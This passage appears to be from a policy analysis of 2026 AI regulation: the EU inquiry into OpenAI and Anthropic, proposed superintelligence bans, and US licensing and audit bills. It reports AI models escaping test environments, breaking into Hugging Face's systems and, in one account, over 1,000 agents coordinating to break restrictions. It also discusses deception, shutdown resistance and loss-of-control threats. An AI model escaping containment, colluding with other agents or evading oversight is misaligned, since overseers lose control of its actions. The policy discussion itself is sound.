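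In October, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, convened the Commission's panel of scientific experts and confirmed an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic. On the panel's advice, the EU's AI Office asked both companies about their security, use of outside evaluators and monitoring of their models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) noted that it is uncertain whether the Act covers models that escape from a test.

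Some lawyers think the AI Act does not apply, because the models were still being tested. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes, in Italian, a Commission official who accepted that the rules do not apply during testing. But the official said they start to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

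The official's position is attractive as policy but hard to find in the text. Article 2(8) depends on whether the company has placed the model on the market or put it into service, and it does not mention test environments. Under the Act, placing a model on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, and OpenAI did not supply anything to Hugging Face when its models broke in. The exemption does exclude "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, and neither company planned to test its models on a third party's servers.

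The Commission may have a better argument. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter as saying that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this view, the developer breached its duty to assess and reduce a model's risks throughout its life, including before release. The argument is strongest for models that the companies were already selling or went on to sell. It is weaker for a model never meant for customers, and *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that OpenAI's own report gave an internal-only research model "the broadest confirmed role" in the Hugging Face incident. Andrš argues that companies cannot assume such models are outside the Act.

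On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3% of the company's annual sales.

The choice of argument will affect more than these two cases. If the Act applies only because the models escaped, a developer could let a model build its successor inside the company's own network and remain exempt as long as nothing gets out. If the duty to assess risk covers internal research, the Commission could question that developer before anything went wrong.

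## Proposals to ban AI by what it is able to do

European lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model that only its developer uses. Some legislators and researchers would remove that doubt by making it illegal to build certain systems. Most of their proposals would set limits on what a system is able to do.

### The argument from irreversible harm

Governments usually let people use a new technology and tighten the rules after accidents. Cars had been killing Americans for more than half a century before federal rules required seat belts. This approach works as long as enough people survive each accident to learn from it.

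Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that correcting rules after something goes wrong would fail for superintelligence. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They accept that humanity would probably survive AI-assisted wars or biological attacks, but say that if an AI system permanently took power from people, nobody could correct the rules.

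They doubt that developers could make such a system safe in advance. A model's behaviour comes from billions or trillions of numbers set by an automated training process, not from code that engineers write line by line, and nobody can read a goal in those numbers or edit it by hand. Developers still struggle with much easier problems, such as stopping models from lying to users. The hardest problems may appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. Testing might not help either, because the test itself could cause the accident, as happened on a small scale in the summer of 2026.

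Scher and colleagues want to halt development before any system can automate AI research, because such systems might produce far more capable ones within months or a few years. Some of this acceleration has begun. Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, cites a November 2026 estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. The estimate is good evidence of faster progress, but it does not show that people are about to lose control.

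In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, put the chance of catastrophe at 20% that year. Scher and colleagues argue that even 10% is unacceptable, since governments take strict precautions against nuclear accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. But these figures are personal judgements, and people who give similar ones can disagree about policy. Dario Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%, and his company still builds frontier models.

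Some employees of AI companies support a ban. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and said "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, called existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path.

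Sanders relies more on recent events. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. A limit on how AI may be used would have done little good during that time, because nobody knew what the agents were doing.

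### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar introduced their bill (S. 5493 in the Senate) on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence, outlaw systems with certain warning signs, and pause work on the most advanced models until a new federal department wrote rules for them.

One of the bill's two definitions of superintelligence covers AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", according to the sponsors' announcement, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The sponsors' summary from earlier that month had set a lower threshold, which would have banned any system that matched people across a broad range of tasks.

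Whether a model outperforms people in "most domains" is hard to measure. Suppose a regulator tests a model on 1,000 tasks and it beats people on 520 of them, so it counts as superintelligent. The developer objects that 100 of the tasks, all of which the model won, are nearly identical coding exercises, and merges them into 10. The model now wins 430 of 910 tasks and is legal. The result also depends on whether the model is compared with an ordinary person or with the best specialist in each field.

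The other definition covers AI that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. It describes the feared harm more directly, but nobody can safely test whether an AI meets it, so a regulator would have to judge from lesser abilities, such as breaking into computers or resisting shutdown.

The bill therefore also restricts systems that have not reached superintelligence. It lists six "precursor" traits, which it describes as ones that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to Reason. Reason and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describe traits that include the capacity to:

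- "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development;
- get around restrictions to hack into computers;
- help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceive humans;
- modify its own functions.

Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed even one prohibited trait. The ban on deployment covers internal as well as external use, so a developer could not avoid it by giving its research model only to its own staff. The bans on funding and possession reach well beyond developers. They would apply to an investor who paid for the training and a university that had downloaded a copy.

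Criminal liability requires recklessness, which in American law generally means ignoring a known, substantial and unjustifiable risk. A research director may be reckless if she reads a report that her half-trained model will probably be able to run AI experiments unaided and then tells her team to finish the training, even if she hopes the report is wrong. She probably would not be reckless if every test had indicated that the model would lack that ability.

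Company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and the government could seize intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, would force a company to dissolve and stop doing business permanently. The sponsors compare the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

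The pause would apply to systems whose training took 10^25 or more operations, according to the sponsors' section-by-section summary, as reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The AI Act imposes extra duties at the same threshold, whereas S. 5493 would make the developer stop work.

The pause would start at once and end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. This condition gives a lot of power to whoever controls the department's budget and appointments. A Congress that disliked AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts unfunded, and a president who favored AI could end it sooner by quickly appointing people who would write weak rules.

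After the pause, companies would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release. The department could also order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled.

### Three other drafts

Proposals in Britain, in the House of Representatives and for an international agreement share the aim of S. 5493 but would ban different things.

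| Draft | What it would ban | What it would restrict without banning |
|---|---|---|
| S. 5493 | Superintelligence, and any system with a precursor trait | Other systems trained with 10^25 or more operations |
| UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | AI that can seriously damage national security by defeating public authorities | Resources that could help someone build such AI |
| Rep. Ro Khanna's proposal | For now, AI that can improve itself and change its objectives without human input | Frontier developers, through a new agency with auditors inside each one |
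| Draft international agreement | Training runs above 10^24 operations, and research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect | Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations |

The campaign group ControlAI drafted the British bill, and the MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September 2026. Mondaq (2026) quotes the bill's definition, which covers AI that can cause serious damage to the country's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". The definition doesn't compare AI with human intelligence, so a system that surpassed every doctor and mathematician would be legal if it posed no threat to the authorities. A much narrower hacking system might be illegal if it could cripple police and military communications.

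This avoids arguments about how many tasks make up "most domains", but it makes a system's legality depend on how strong the defences against it are. An AI system that could shut down a badly protected emergency network might become legal, without any change to the system, after the government improved the network's defences. The British bill also uses "precursor" differently from S. 5493, to mean a resource or input that could contribute to building superintelligence. The authorities would monitor and restrict these precursors.

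Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, and few of these become law without the government's support. The government has already rejected a milder proposal from members of the House of Lords for emergency powers to shut down AI systems and data centres. The Cabinet Office said the UK cannot "simply turn AI off", and blocking access would not stop people elsewhere from developing or misusing the technology.

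Khanna announced his plan in late September. His ban would last until the federal government had created proper safeguards, according to Common Dreams. He would apply criminal penalties to developers who disable safeguards, shutdown switches, logging or containment, or who "knowingly deploy an unauthorized system". A prosecutor could often prove these specific acts from a company's own records. Knowledge is harder to prove than recklessness, so the research director in the earlier example would be less likely to be convicted under this wording.

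Khanna's description of the banned technology is narrower than the first trait in S. 5493. If AI did 95% of the work on a new model while a person chose the goals and approved the result, AI would have greatly accelerated the research, but the model would not have improved itself "without human input". Khanna's wording would therefore not cover the arrangement Anthropic considers most likely. A developer could also try to stay within the law by having an employee approve each stage without examining it.

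A developer cannot be sure what a model will be able to do until it has trained it, so under a capability ban such as S. 5493 it might discover the offence only when it tests the finished model. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement avoids this problem by limiting computation, which can be estimated before training starts. By the usual formula, training a model with 20 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens of text takes about 9.6 × 10^23 operations, so the developer would need approval and monitoring. Doubling the text would make the training illegal. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^21 operations and would need no permission.

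Inspectors would enforce these limits by tracking AI chips. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. But a limit on computation weakens over time because better algorithms produce more capable AI with the same number of operations. The agreement would therefore also restrict research into such algorithms, and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. This may be its most intrusive part, since researchers can develop ideas without a data centre.

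The United States and China would lead the agreement, which could last for decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for it. They also accept that it could expose sensitive information, give authoritarian governments some new opportunities and impose costs on industry.

### Models already in use

The draft agreement would let people keep using current, safe AI, but S. 5493 might not. Schlangen argues in Reason that the bill would criminalise models that the leading companies already have. He cites the sponsors' September announcement, in which they say that AI models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the list of precursors. Lawyers could argue about whether a doubling in speed counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but Schlangen points out that the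 bill's ban on automating research has no such qualifier.

His reading is plausible, and other traits on the list support it. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that current models lie to their users, which looks like a capacity to deceive humans. Read literally, the list could also cover a poker program that bluffs or a spam filter that adjusts itself every night. A court might avoid such results by requiring that the trait actually "could lead to" superintelligence, but few companies would risk dissolution by relying on a court to do so.

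The sponsors may not see this as an objection. Casar said in the announcement that the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities, including "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". If today's models have that capacity, he seems to want the law to cover them. Schlangen also complains that the bill punishes systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. Supporters would answer that this is the law's purpose, and that governments ban private ownership of nuclear weapons without waiting for someone to detonate one. But a model's abilities can be harder to detect than a bomb's materials, because they may become apparent only when someone asks the model the right question.

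Roll Call reports that Casar also said the bill would not pause all AI. That is true of a small program that reads X-rays, but doubtful for the general models most people use, because merely possessing a model that displayed a listed trait would be an offence.

The bill offers one way to avoid the ban, since the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Developers would need to know whether blocking a capability counts as removing it. Anthropic's classifiers on Claude Fable 5, for example, restricted what customers could get from the model but left its abilities intact. A model with good filters could pass a test of what customers can obtain, but a test of the underlying model would ban it regardless of its filters. The second test might be safer if attackers could steal the model and run it without the filters.

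Casar has since proposed a narrower "skinny bill" to ban recursive self-improvement, which he thinks could attract Republican support. When asked how the ban would work, he pointed to S. 5493. According to Reason, that bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and does not define it. The narrower bill would therefore need its own definition.

### Lost benefits and rival countries

Daniel Castro of ITIF objects that a ban would hold back medicine and science. Casar also hopes for "medical breakthroughs" but says AI below the bill's limits could still produce them. Existing specialised tools probably could. But general models that are good at medical research are often good at AI research too, and the bill has no obvious way to allow one and forbid the other. Scher and colleagues more directly list beneficial capabilities among the things their agreement would give up.

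As a rough calculation, suppose a ten-year ban delayed treatments that would have saved 5 million lives a year, or 50 million in total. With 8 billion people alive, the ban would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.625 percentage points. A ban that reduced a 10% chance to 9% would therefore be worth having. But if other countries built the same system anyway, the ban might lower the chance by almost nothing. Supporters of a ban therefore have to show that it would work, as well as that the danger is high.

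One difficulty with S. 5493 is that its pause would begin before any other country had agreed to one. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Even a joint pause with China might gain only a couple of years unless other countries also had to comply. They concluded that a halt must cover every country.

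Sanders and Casar would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, and Sanders has urged Trump to work with Xi Jinping on a ban. An American pause could make talks easier by showing that the United States was willing to accept the drawbacks of a pause itself. It could also give China a reason to delay the talks while Chinese developers caught up. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but did not endorse their ban. He called for "a more measured approach", and had earlier urged Trump and Xi to reach an enforceable, verifiable deal.

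Trump opposes these proposals. At the United Nations in September, he said of superintelligence, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He was using "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, because he had decided that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, so it is unclear whether he was rejecting a ban on the systems Sanders and Casar have in mind or any limits on AI.

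## Proposals to allow advanced AI under conditions set by a regulator

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner before it carries passengers. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposed treating frontier models similarly, with mandatory technical tests and a government power to block or reverse the release of a model that failed them. The leading bills in Congress take broadly this approach. Companies could keep building and selling advanced AI, but someone outside the company would check it.

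A regulator can set conditions that remove a danger while keeping the product in use. After a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, the FAA grounded 171 aircraft of that type, then let them fly again within weeks, after inspections. A regulator could likewise let hospitals use a model for cancer research while forbidding its developer to use it to develop the next model until further tests were complete. S. 5493 would not allow this, because it would ban the model itself if it could automate AI research.

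Conditions are also easier to revise than a ban. Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that a technology's effects are hard to anticipate until it is too late to manage them easily. He thinks detailed rules written in 2023 or 2024 could easily have missed the worst risks, so Anthropic supported laws that made companies disclose their tests. By June he wanted tests that a model could fail. He might accept harsher measures if the most powerful systems came to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft, but he did not want to write those measures in advance. An agency can also loosen its requirements and drop a test that finds no problems, whereas Congress would have to pass another statute to narrow a ban. Supporters of a ban reply that the evidence for tightening the rules might arrive too late.

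### What the states already require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 mostly require disclosure. Anthropic supported all three.

As enacted in 2025, California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They must publish basic information about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state. A developer that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before is a "large frontier developer", which must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarize for the state the risks from using its models internally. New York's law is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

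Both triggers have weaknesses. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a trigger based on a model's training computation may soon go out of date, and that risk increasingly depends on the software around a model and the computing power that runs it. They would regulate large AI developers as businesses, much as American law regulates banks and insurers. The revenue test partly does this, but a company with no product to sell, like Safe Superintelligence in Ball's example, could train the world's most powerful model and still have only the lighter duties. Ball's draft statute would avoid this by counting research spending.

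The state laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a "single incident". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a federal draft of June 2026 omits the words "single incident". Suppose criminals use a model to attack 20 hospitals on different days, and each attack seriously injures five people. The total of 100 is well over the federal threshold, but under the state laws a developer could argue that no single incident came close to the threshold of 50.

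The duties apply before anyone is hurt, because the threshold only identifies the risks that a developer must assess and plan for. If tests suggested that a model could help an amateur make a nerve agent, a large developer in California would have to deal with that risk under its framework, even if no customer had ever asked for such help. SB 53 lets California fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, such as failing to follow its own framework, but it gives no official the power to keep a model off the market.

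*California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* (Wiblin) describes recommendations from California Gov. Gavin Newsom that would let the state order an emergency shutdown, place independent evaluators at every major AI company, and cap the computing power that a company devotes to having AI do AI research. Under a 5% cap, for example, a company with 200,000 chips could use at most 10,000 for such research. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to carry out the recommendations, but the legislature has not yet voted on any of them.

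### The federal bills compared

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Reps. Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released on 4 June. Its safety rules appear to draw on the three state laws (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). They use the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, and apply to frontier model developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

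The draft went beyond the state laws by requiring licensed auditors to check every six months that each developer was following its own safety plan. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. A 30-day delay in an audit could therefore lead to a $30 million penalty, which is 6% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million and 0.06% for one that brings in $50 billion.

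In return, the draft would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, a restriction known as preemption. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged that its preemption would make it do more harm than good.

According to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, seven weeks after the draft. Preemption was still planned in September, when Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Trahan's office said the three states' frontier laws "would be federalized". Trahan's revised version, released in November, instead sets a federal minimum that states can exceed. It also adds recursive self-improvement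 as a category of catastrophic risk, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the new bill.

Two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Utah Republican, Celeste Maloy, are proposing the SAFE AI Act. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs promised civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Maloy seems to support the act partly because it would leave Utah free to write its own safeguards.

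| Proposal | Trigger | Condition | Who tests or decides | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Deploying a frontier model, inside the company or outside it | Government safety standards; CAISI can also require bounds on growth and levels of human oversight | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary can block a release and give emergency orders to halt |
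| MONITOR Act | Releasing an advanced model | Approval before release | Independent verification organisations test; the government approves | The government can withhold approval |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Training frontier models | Published risk plans, incident reports and outside review | Independent verification organisations | Emergency shutdown |
| FRONTIER Act, November version | As in July, with recursive self-improvement among the risks | Outside evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | The government can block dangerous models |
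| AEGIS Act (Anthropic's draft) | Frontier models | Disclosure and continuous auditing | Auditors who need no government licence | A judge can block a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | A developer's voluntary agreement to let the government test its model before release | Disclosure, on request, of how far AI did the research | The director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | None |

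MONITOR and SAFE apply their main conditions at different stages, which matters a great deal for automated research. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, MONITOR requires approval for release, so a company that used its best model only internally, to design the next one, would apparently need no approval until it released a model. Under SAFE, government evaluators would test a model before internal use as well as before release.

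SAFE is also the only one of these bills that could directly limit the speed of development. CAISI could require a developer to "specify ... and adhere to bounds" on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". A bound on capabilities might limit a new model's score on an agreed set of tests to ten points above its predecessor's. A bound on inputs might limit the computation used for training to three times the previous model's, so if that model took 2 × 10^25 operations, the next could take up to 6 × 10^25.

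The bound on inputs is easier to check, because the developer can calculate the figure before training starts. But automated researchers could find better training methods that produce a much stronger model from the same computation. CAISI would probably also need a bound on capabilities, which would catch that improvement, though perhaps only after the model existed.

The word "specify" could weaken the provision, because it suggests that the developer proposes the bounds. If CAISI could not reject a generous proposal, a company planning to triple its computation could set a limit of four times the current level and comply without changing its plans. CAISI's power over human oversight looks firmer. It could require, for example, that a qualified researcher approve each large training run.

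Rep. George Whitesides's *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) would provide some of the measurements that such limits depend on. The director of NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, could not agree to test a frontier model before its release unless the developer promised to disclose, on request, how much of the research behind the model AI had done. The director could ask for figures the developer already kept, an estimate of how much of the AI's work no human had reviewed, and the method behind the estimate. The tests would also have to measure how well the model could do AI research on its own.

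The estimate of unreviewed work would be especially useful because Anthropic's statement that Claude writes more than 80% of its new code doesn't show whether engineers check every line or only a sample. But the duty applies only to developers that enter a voluntary agreement. A company with embarrassing figures could decline to be tested, and the government would then learn less about its model than it does now.

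### Anthropic's draft bill and its critics

In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic was quietly showing lawmakers a bill of its own, the AEGIS Act. Anthropic confirmed that it had written the draft (Neely, 2026, *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*). The bill would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage.

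The figures resemble those in the state laws, but California's identify the risks a company has to plan for, whereas those in Anthropic's draft determine when the government may intervene. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported complaints that the draft would let technology firms dictate "acceptable body counts". Neely, an adviser on AI governance, fairly answers that setting a threshold for one government power does not mean that smaller harms are acceptable. He is also right that much will depend on the meaning of "imminent".

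A legal power limited to imminent harm would cover a model that is about to help someone release a pathogen, but it is poorly suited to automated research, where the harm, if it comes, could be several generations of models away. Suppose tests show that a new model can design its successor without supervision, and the developer plans to let it do so over the next six months. The danger might be very great, but the government's lawyers could not tell a judge when or how anyone would be hurt.

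The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose comments thezvi collected, pointed to further obstacles. The agency head would have to show in detail that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would not have to defer to that finding. The judge would also have to consider how an order might harm the developer, but the draft listed no considerations in favor of an order. Calvin said the draft also appeared to stop states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model to protect their citizens from imminent catastrophe. He concluded that the draft would leave people less protected than existing law does.

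Bullock was kinder, calling the draft "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill" and crediting Anthropic for proposing one, which he said was more than other frontier developers had done. He found it weaker than the July version of FRONTIER on emergency shutdowns and on the power to write rules, which was very strong in FRONTIER and almost absent from Anthropic's draft. He found it better at making auditors work continuously and giving them access to information.

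Bullock's sharpest criticism was that the auditors would not need a government licence, so they could compete for customers by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. He observed that Anthropic may trust itself to hire a strict auditor, but it would also have to trust OpenAI and its other rivals to do so. There is some support for this worry in aviation, where the FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft later crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

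Alex Bores, one of the legislators behind New York's RAISE Act, compared the October draft with a policy framework that Anthropic had published in June. Anthropic said there that Congress should not override state law unless the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures it was proposing. Bores found the draft weaker than the framework, and weaker in places than existing state law, including on internal use and deadlines for reporting incidents. He argued that, by Anthropic's own test, the draft should not have overridden state law at all.

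A respectable reason for wanting a judge involved is that, as Bullock noted, emergency powers and rulemaking are the easiest provisions for a president to abuse against a company he dislikes. After the export-law shutdown and the Pentagon's designation, Anthropic had good reason to fear a wide discretionary power. But it could have asked for quick court review of an emergency order, which would let the government act first and still protect a developer from a vindictive official. The risk of abuse also doesn't explain why the auditors should go without a licence.

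### Amodei's five principles

Six weeks after the draft leaked, Amodei published an outline of legislation that was much stronger. He presented it as five principles:

- Developers assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as of releasing it.
- Government agencies or licensed outside firms test and audit models, and the government can block those it finds unsafe.
- Independent evaluators work inside each company with access close to an employee's.
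- A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement.
- The pace of development depends on safety, so the government can block a model's training or deployment if its capabilities pass certain thresholds without matching progress in safeguards.

His June proposal already included outside testing and a power to block deployment. The tests were to cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three risks grow faster. The November principles extend the duties to what a company does with a model before anyone outside has access to it, which is when the model would help build its successor.

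The speed limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help improve future ones. The responsible agency could extend the wait substantially, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*. A developer that finished training such a model on 1 March could not use it for that work until 30 April at the earliest, or 30 May under the longer period. In the meantime, the developer could presumably use the model for safety research and, if it had passed its tests, sell it. The developer could also keep using the previous model to improve the next one.

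Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, thinks this is too permissive. He said Amodei's proposals would let the industry "get dangerously close to the line" of full recursive self-improvement, and that nothing in them would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, Common Dreams reported. The fifth principle partly addresses this concern because it has no fixed end date. After a model's 90 days were up, the government could keep blocking its use if the developer still could not protect it from theft. How strict this would be depends on the thresholds the agency set, which Amodei's outline does not specify.

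Amodei wanted federal law mainly to set minimum standards, which is nearly the opposite of his company's October draft on preemption. He also wanted to keep existing liability law at full strength, so that a company that complied with every safety rule could still have to pay for harm caused by its carelessness. He considered neither regulation nor liability enough on its own. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports his argument that if even one company backs out of its voluntary commitments, it can put the public at risk.

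Bullock called the essay "very good" but said Anthropic now had to be judged on its actions. He said the October draft was the only federal bill the company had supported, and that it did none of the things Amodei was now recommending. He believed Anthropic's official internal position was that the draft had been a mistake, but he did not find this plausible.

Amodei promised to make passing as much of the five principles as possible one of his top priorities as chief executive. Bullock suggested a good way to test this promise. Somebody would write the strong bill that the essay describes, and Anthropic would say publicly whether it supports the bill. SAFE already comes close to such a bill, with its embedded evaluators, tests before internal use and limits on growth.

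thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei about preemption and liability but doubts that the first three principles would change much. The major developers already test their models and publish risk reports, and a company that wanted to could write a report that met the legal requirements and revealed little. Anthropic itself wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its own safety policy. A law that only requires a report will therefore do less than one that lets a regulator reject the report and hold back the model until the developer has fixed the problem.

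### When the tests are inconclusive

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that having a regulator judge models case by case is bound to fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. They warn that companies could keep acting dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval", as quoted by Common Dreams.

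The size of this problem depends on the type of harm. If developers submitted 20 frontier models a year, two of them dangerous, and the tests caught 90% of dangerous models, one dangerous model would get through every five years on average. A country could tolerate that rate if the result were a costly cyberattack, after which the regulator could improve its tests, but not if the result were a permanent loss of human control. Amodei's comparison with aircraft therefore works for the first kind of risk but not the second.

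The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a similar framework and points out that a requirement to pass tests before release is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with every new model. The framework relied on a private assessment industry that someone would have to build from scratch. The institute thinks government testers could be faster and more independent, since there are roughly five frontier developers to examine.

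SAFE relies on the government, while MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on private verifiers. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes such verifiers, defends private verification in a statement published by Capitol Releases. He argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law, so competing verifiers who are held accountable for real results will do better than rules fixed in a statute. Competition may well produce better tests, but only if verifiers gain more from catching a dangerous model than from pleasing the developer that pays them.

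Even good evaluators will sometimes be unsure how dangerous a model is, and the bills differ on what should happen then. For example, evaluators might put the chance that a new model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus at between 5% and 40%, and need three more months to narrow the range. Under MONITOR, the developer would have to wait for government approval. Anthropic's draft would let it release the model immediately unless the Commerce Department persuaded a judge that a catastrophe was imminent, which would be very hard with such a wide range.

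## Can "accelerating research" be defined precisely enough to enforce?

S. 5493, the Sanders and Casar bill, would outlaw systems that can "greatly accelerate" AI research. Developers could face 20 years in prison, and the US Constitution gives them a right to know how much acceleration would be illegal.

### Fair notice

Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, American courts will not enforce a criminal statute if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it is so loose that police and prosecutors can decide whom to charge. In a leading case, *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court considered an Oklahoma law that made it a crime for state contractors to pay less than the "current rate" of daily wages in the "locality". Wages are easy to count, but employers paid a range of wages for the same work, and the law did not specify which was the current rate or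 how far the locality extended. The Court struck down the law because people of common intelligence would have to guess what it meant.

"Greatly accelerate" is similarly unclear because it doesn't specify a baseline. A laboratory's research could be faster than it was last year, faster than a rival's, or faster than it would be without AI, and these comparisons can give very different answers. The bill's recklessness requirement helps a little, because courts are more forgiving of unclear wording when prosecutors must also prove a guilty state of mind. A company that had handed all its research to AI could hardly complain that the phrase was unclear in borderline cases, but most of the leading developers are close to borderline.

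A broader definition would be clearer but would make a much worse criminal law. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from a research centre at Georgetown University, defines AI R&D automation as "any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI R&D". That definition suits a workshop, but in a criminal statute it would cover a tool that saves a programmer ten minutes by completing her lines of code. Every developer would be breaking the law, and prosecutors could charge whichever one they disliked.

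A limit can also be clear even when violations are hard to prove. If the law forbids more than twice the 2024 rate of improvement on a named index, developers know what is forbidden, even if experts later disagree about whether someone exceeded that rate. The vagueness doctrine does not invalidate such a limit, but prosecutors would still need enough evidence to prove a violation beyond reasonable doubt to get a criminal conviction.

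Agencies can write less precise rules. Their penalties are usually civil, and courts tolerate looser wording in business regulation, partly because a company can ask the agency what a rule means before acting. An agency must still give fair notice before it punishes anyone, so CAISI would have to publish the levels of human oversight it expected before enforcing them.

### METR's measurement of Anthropic

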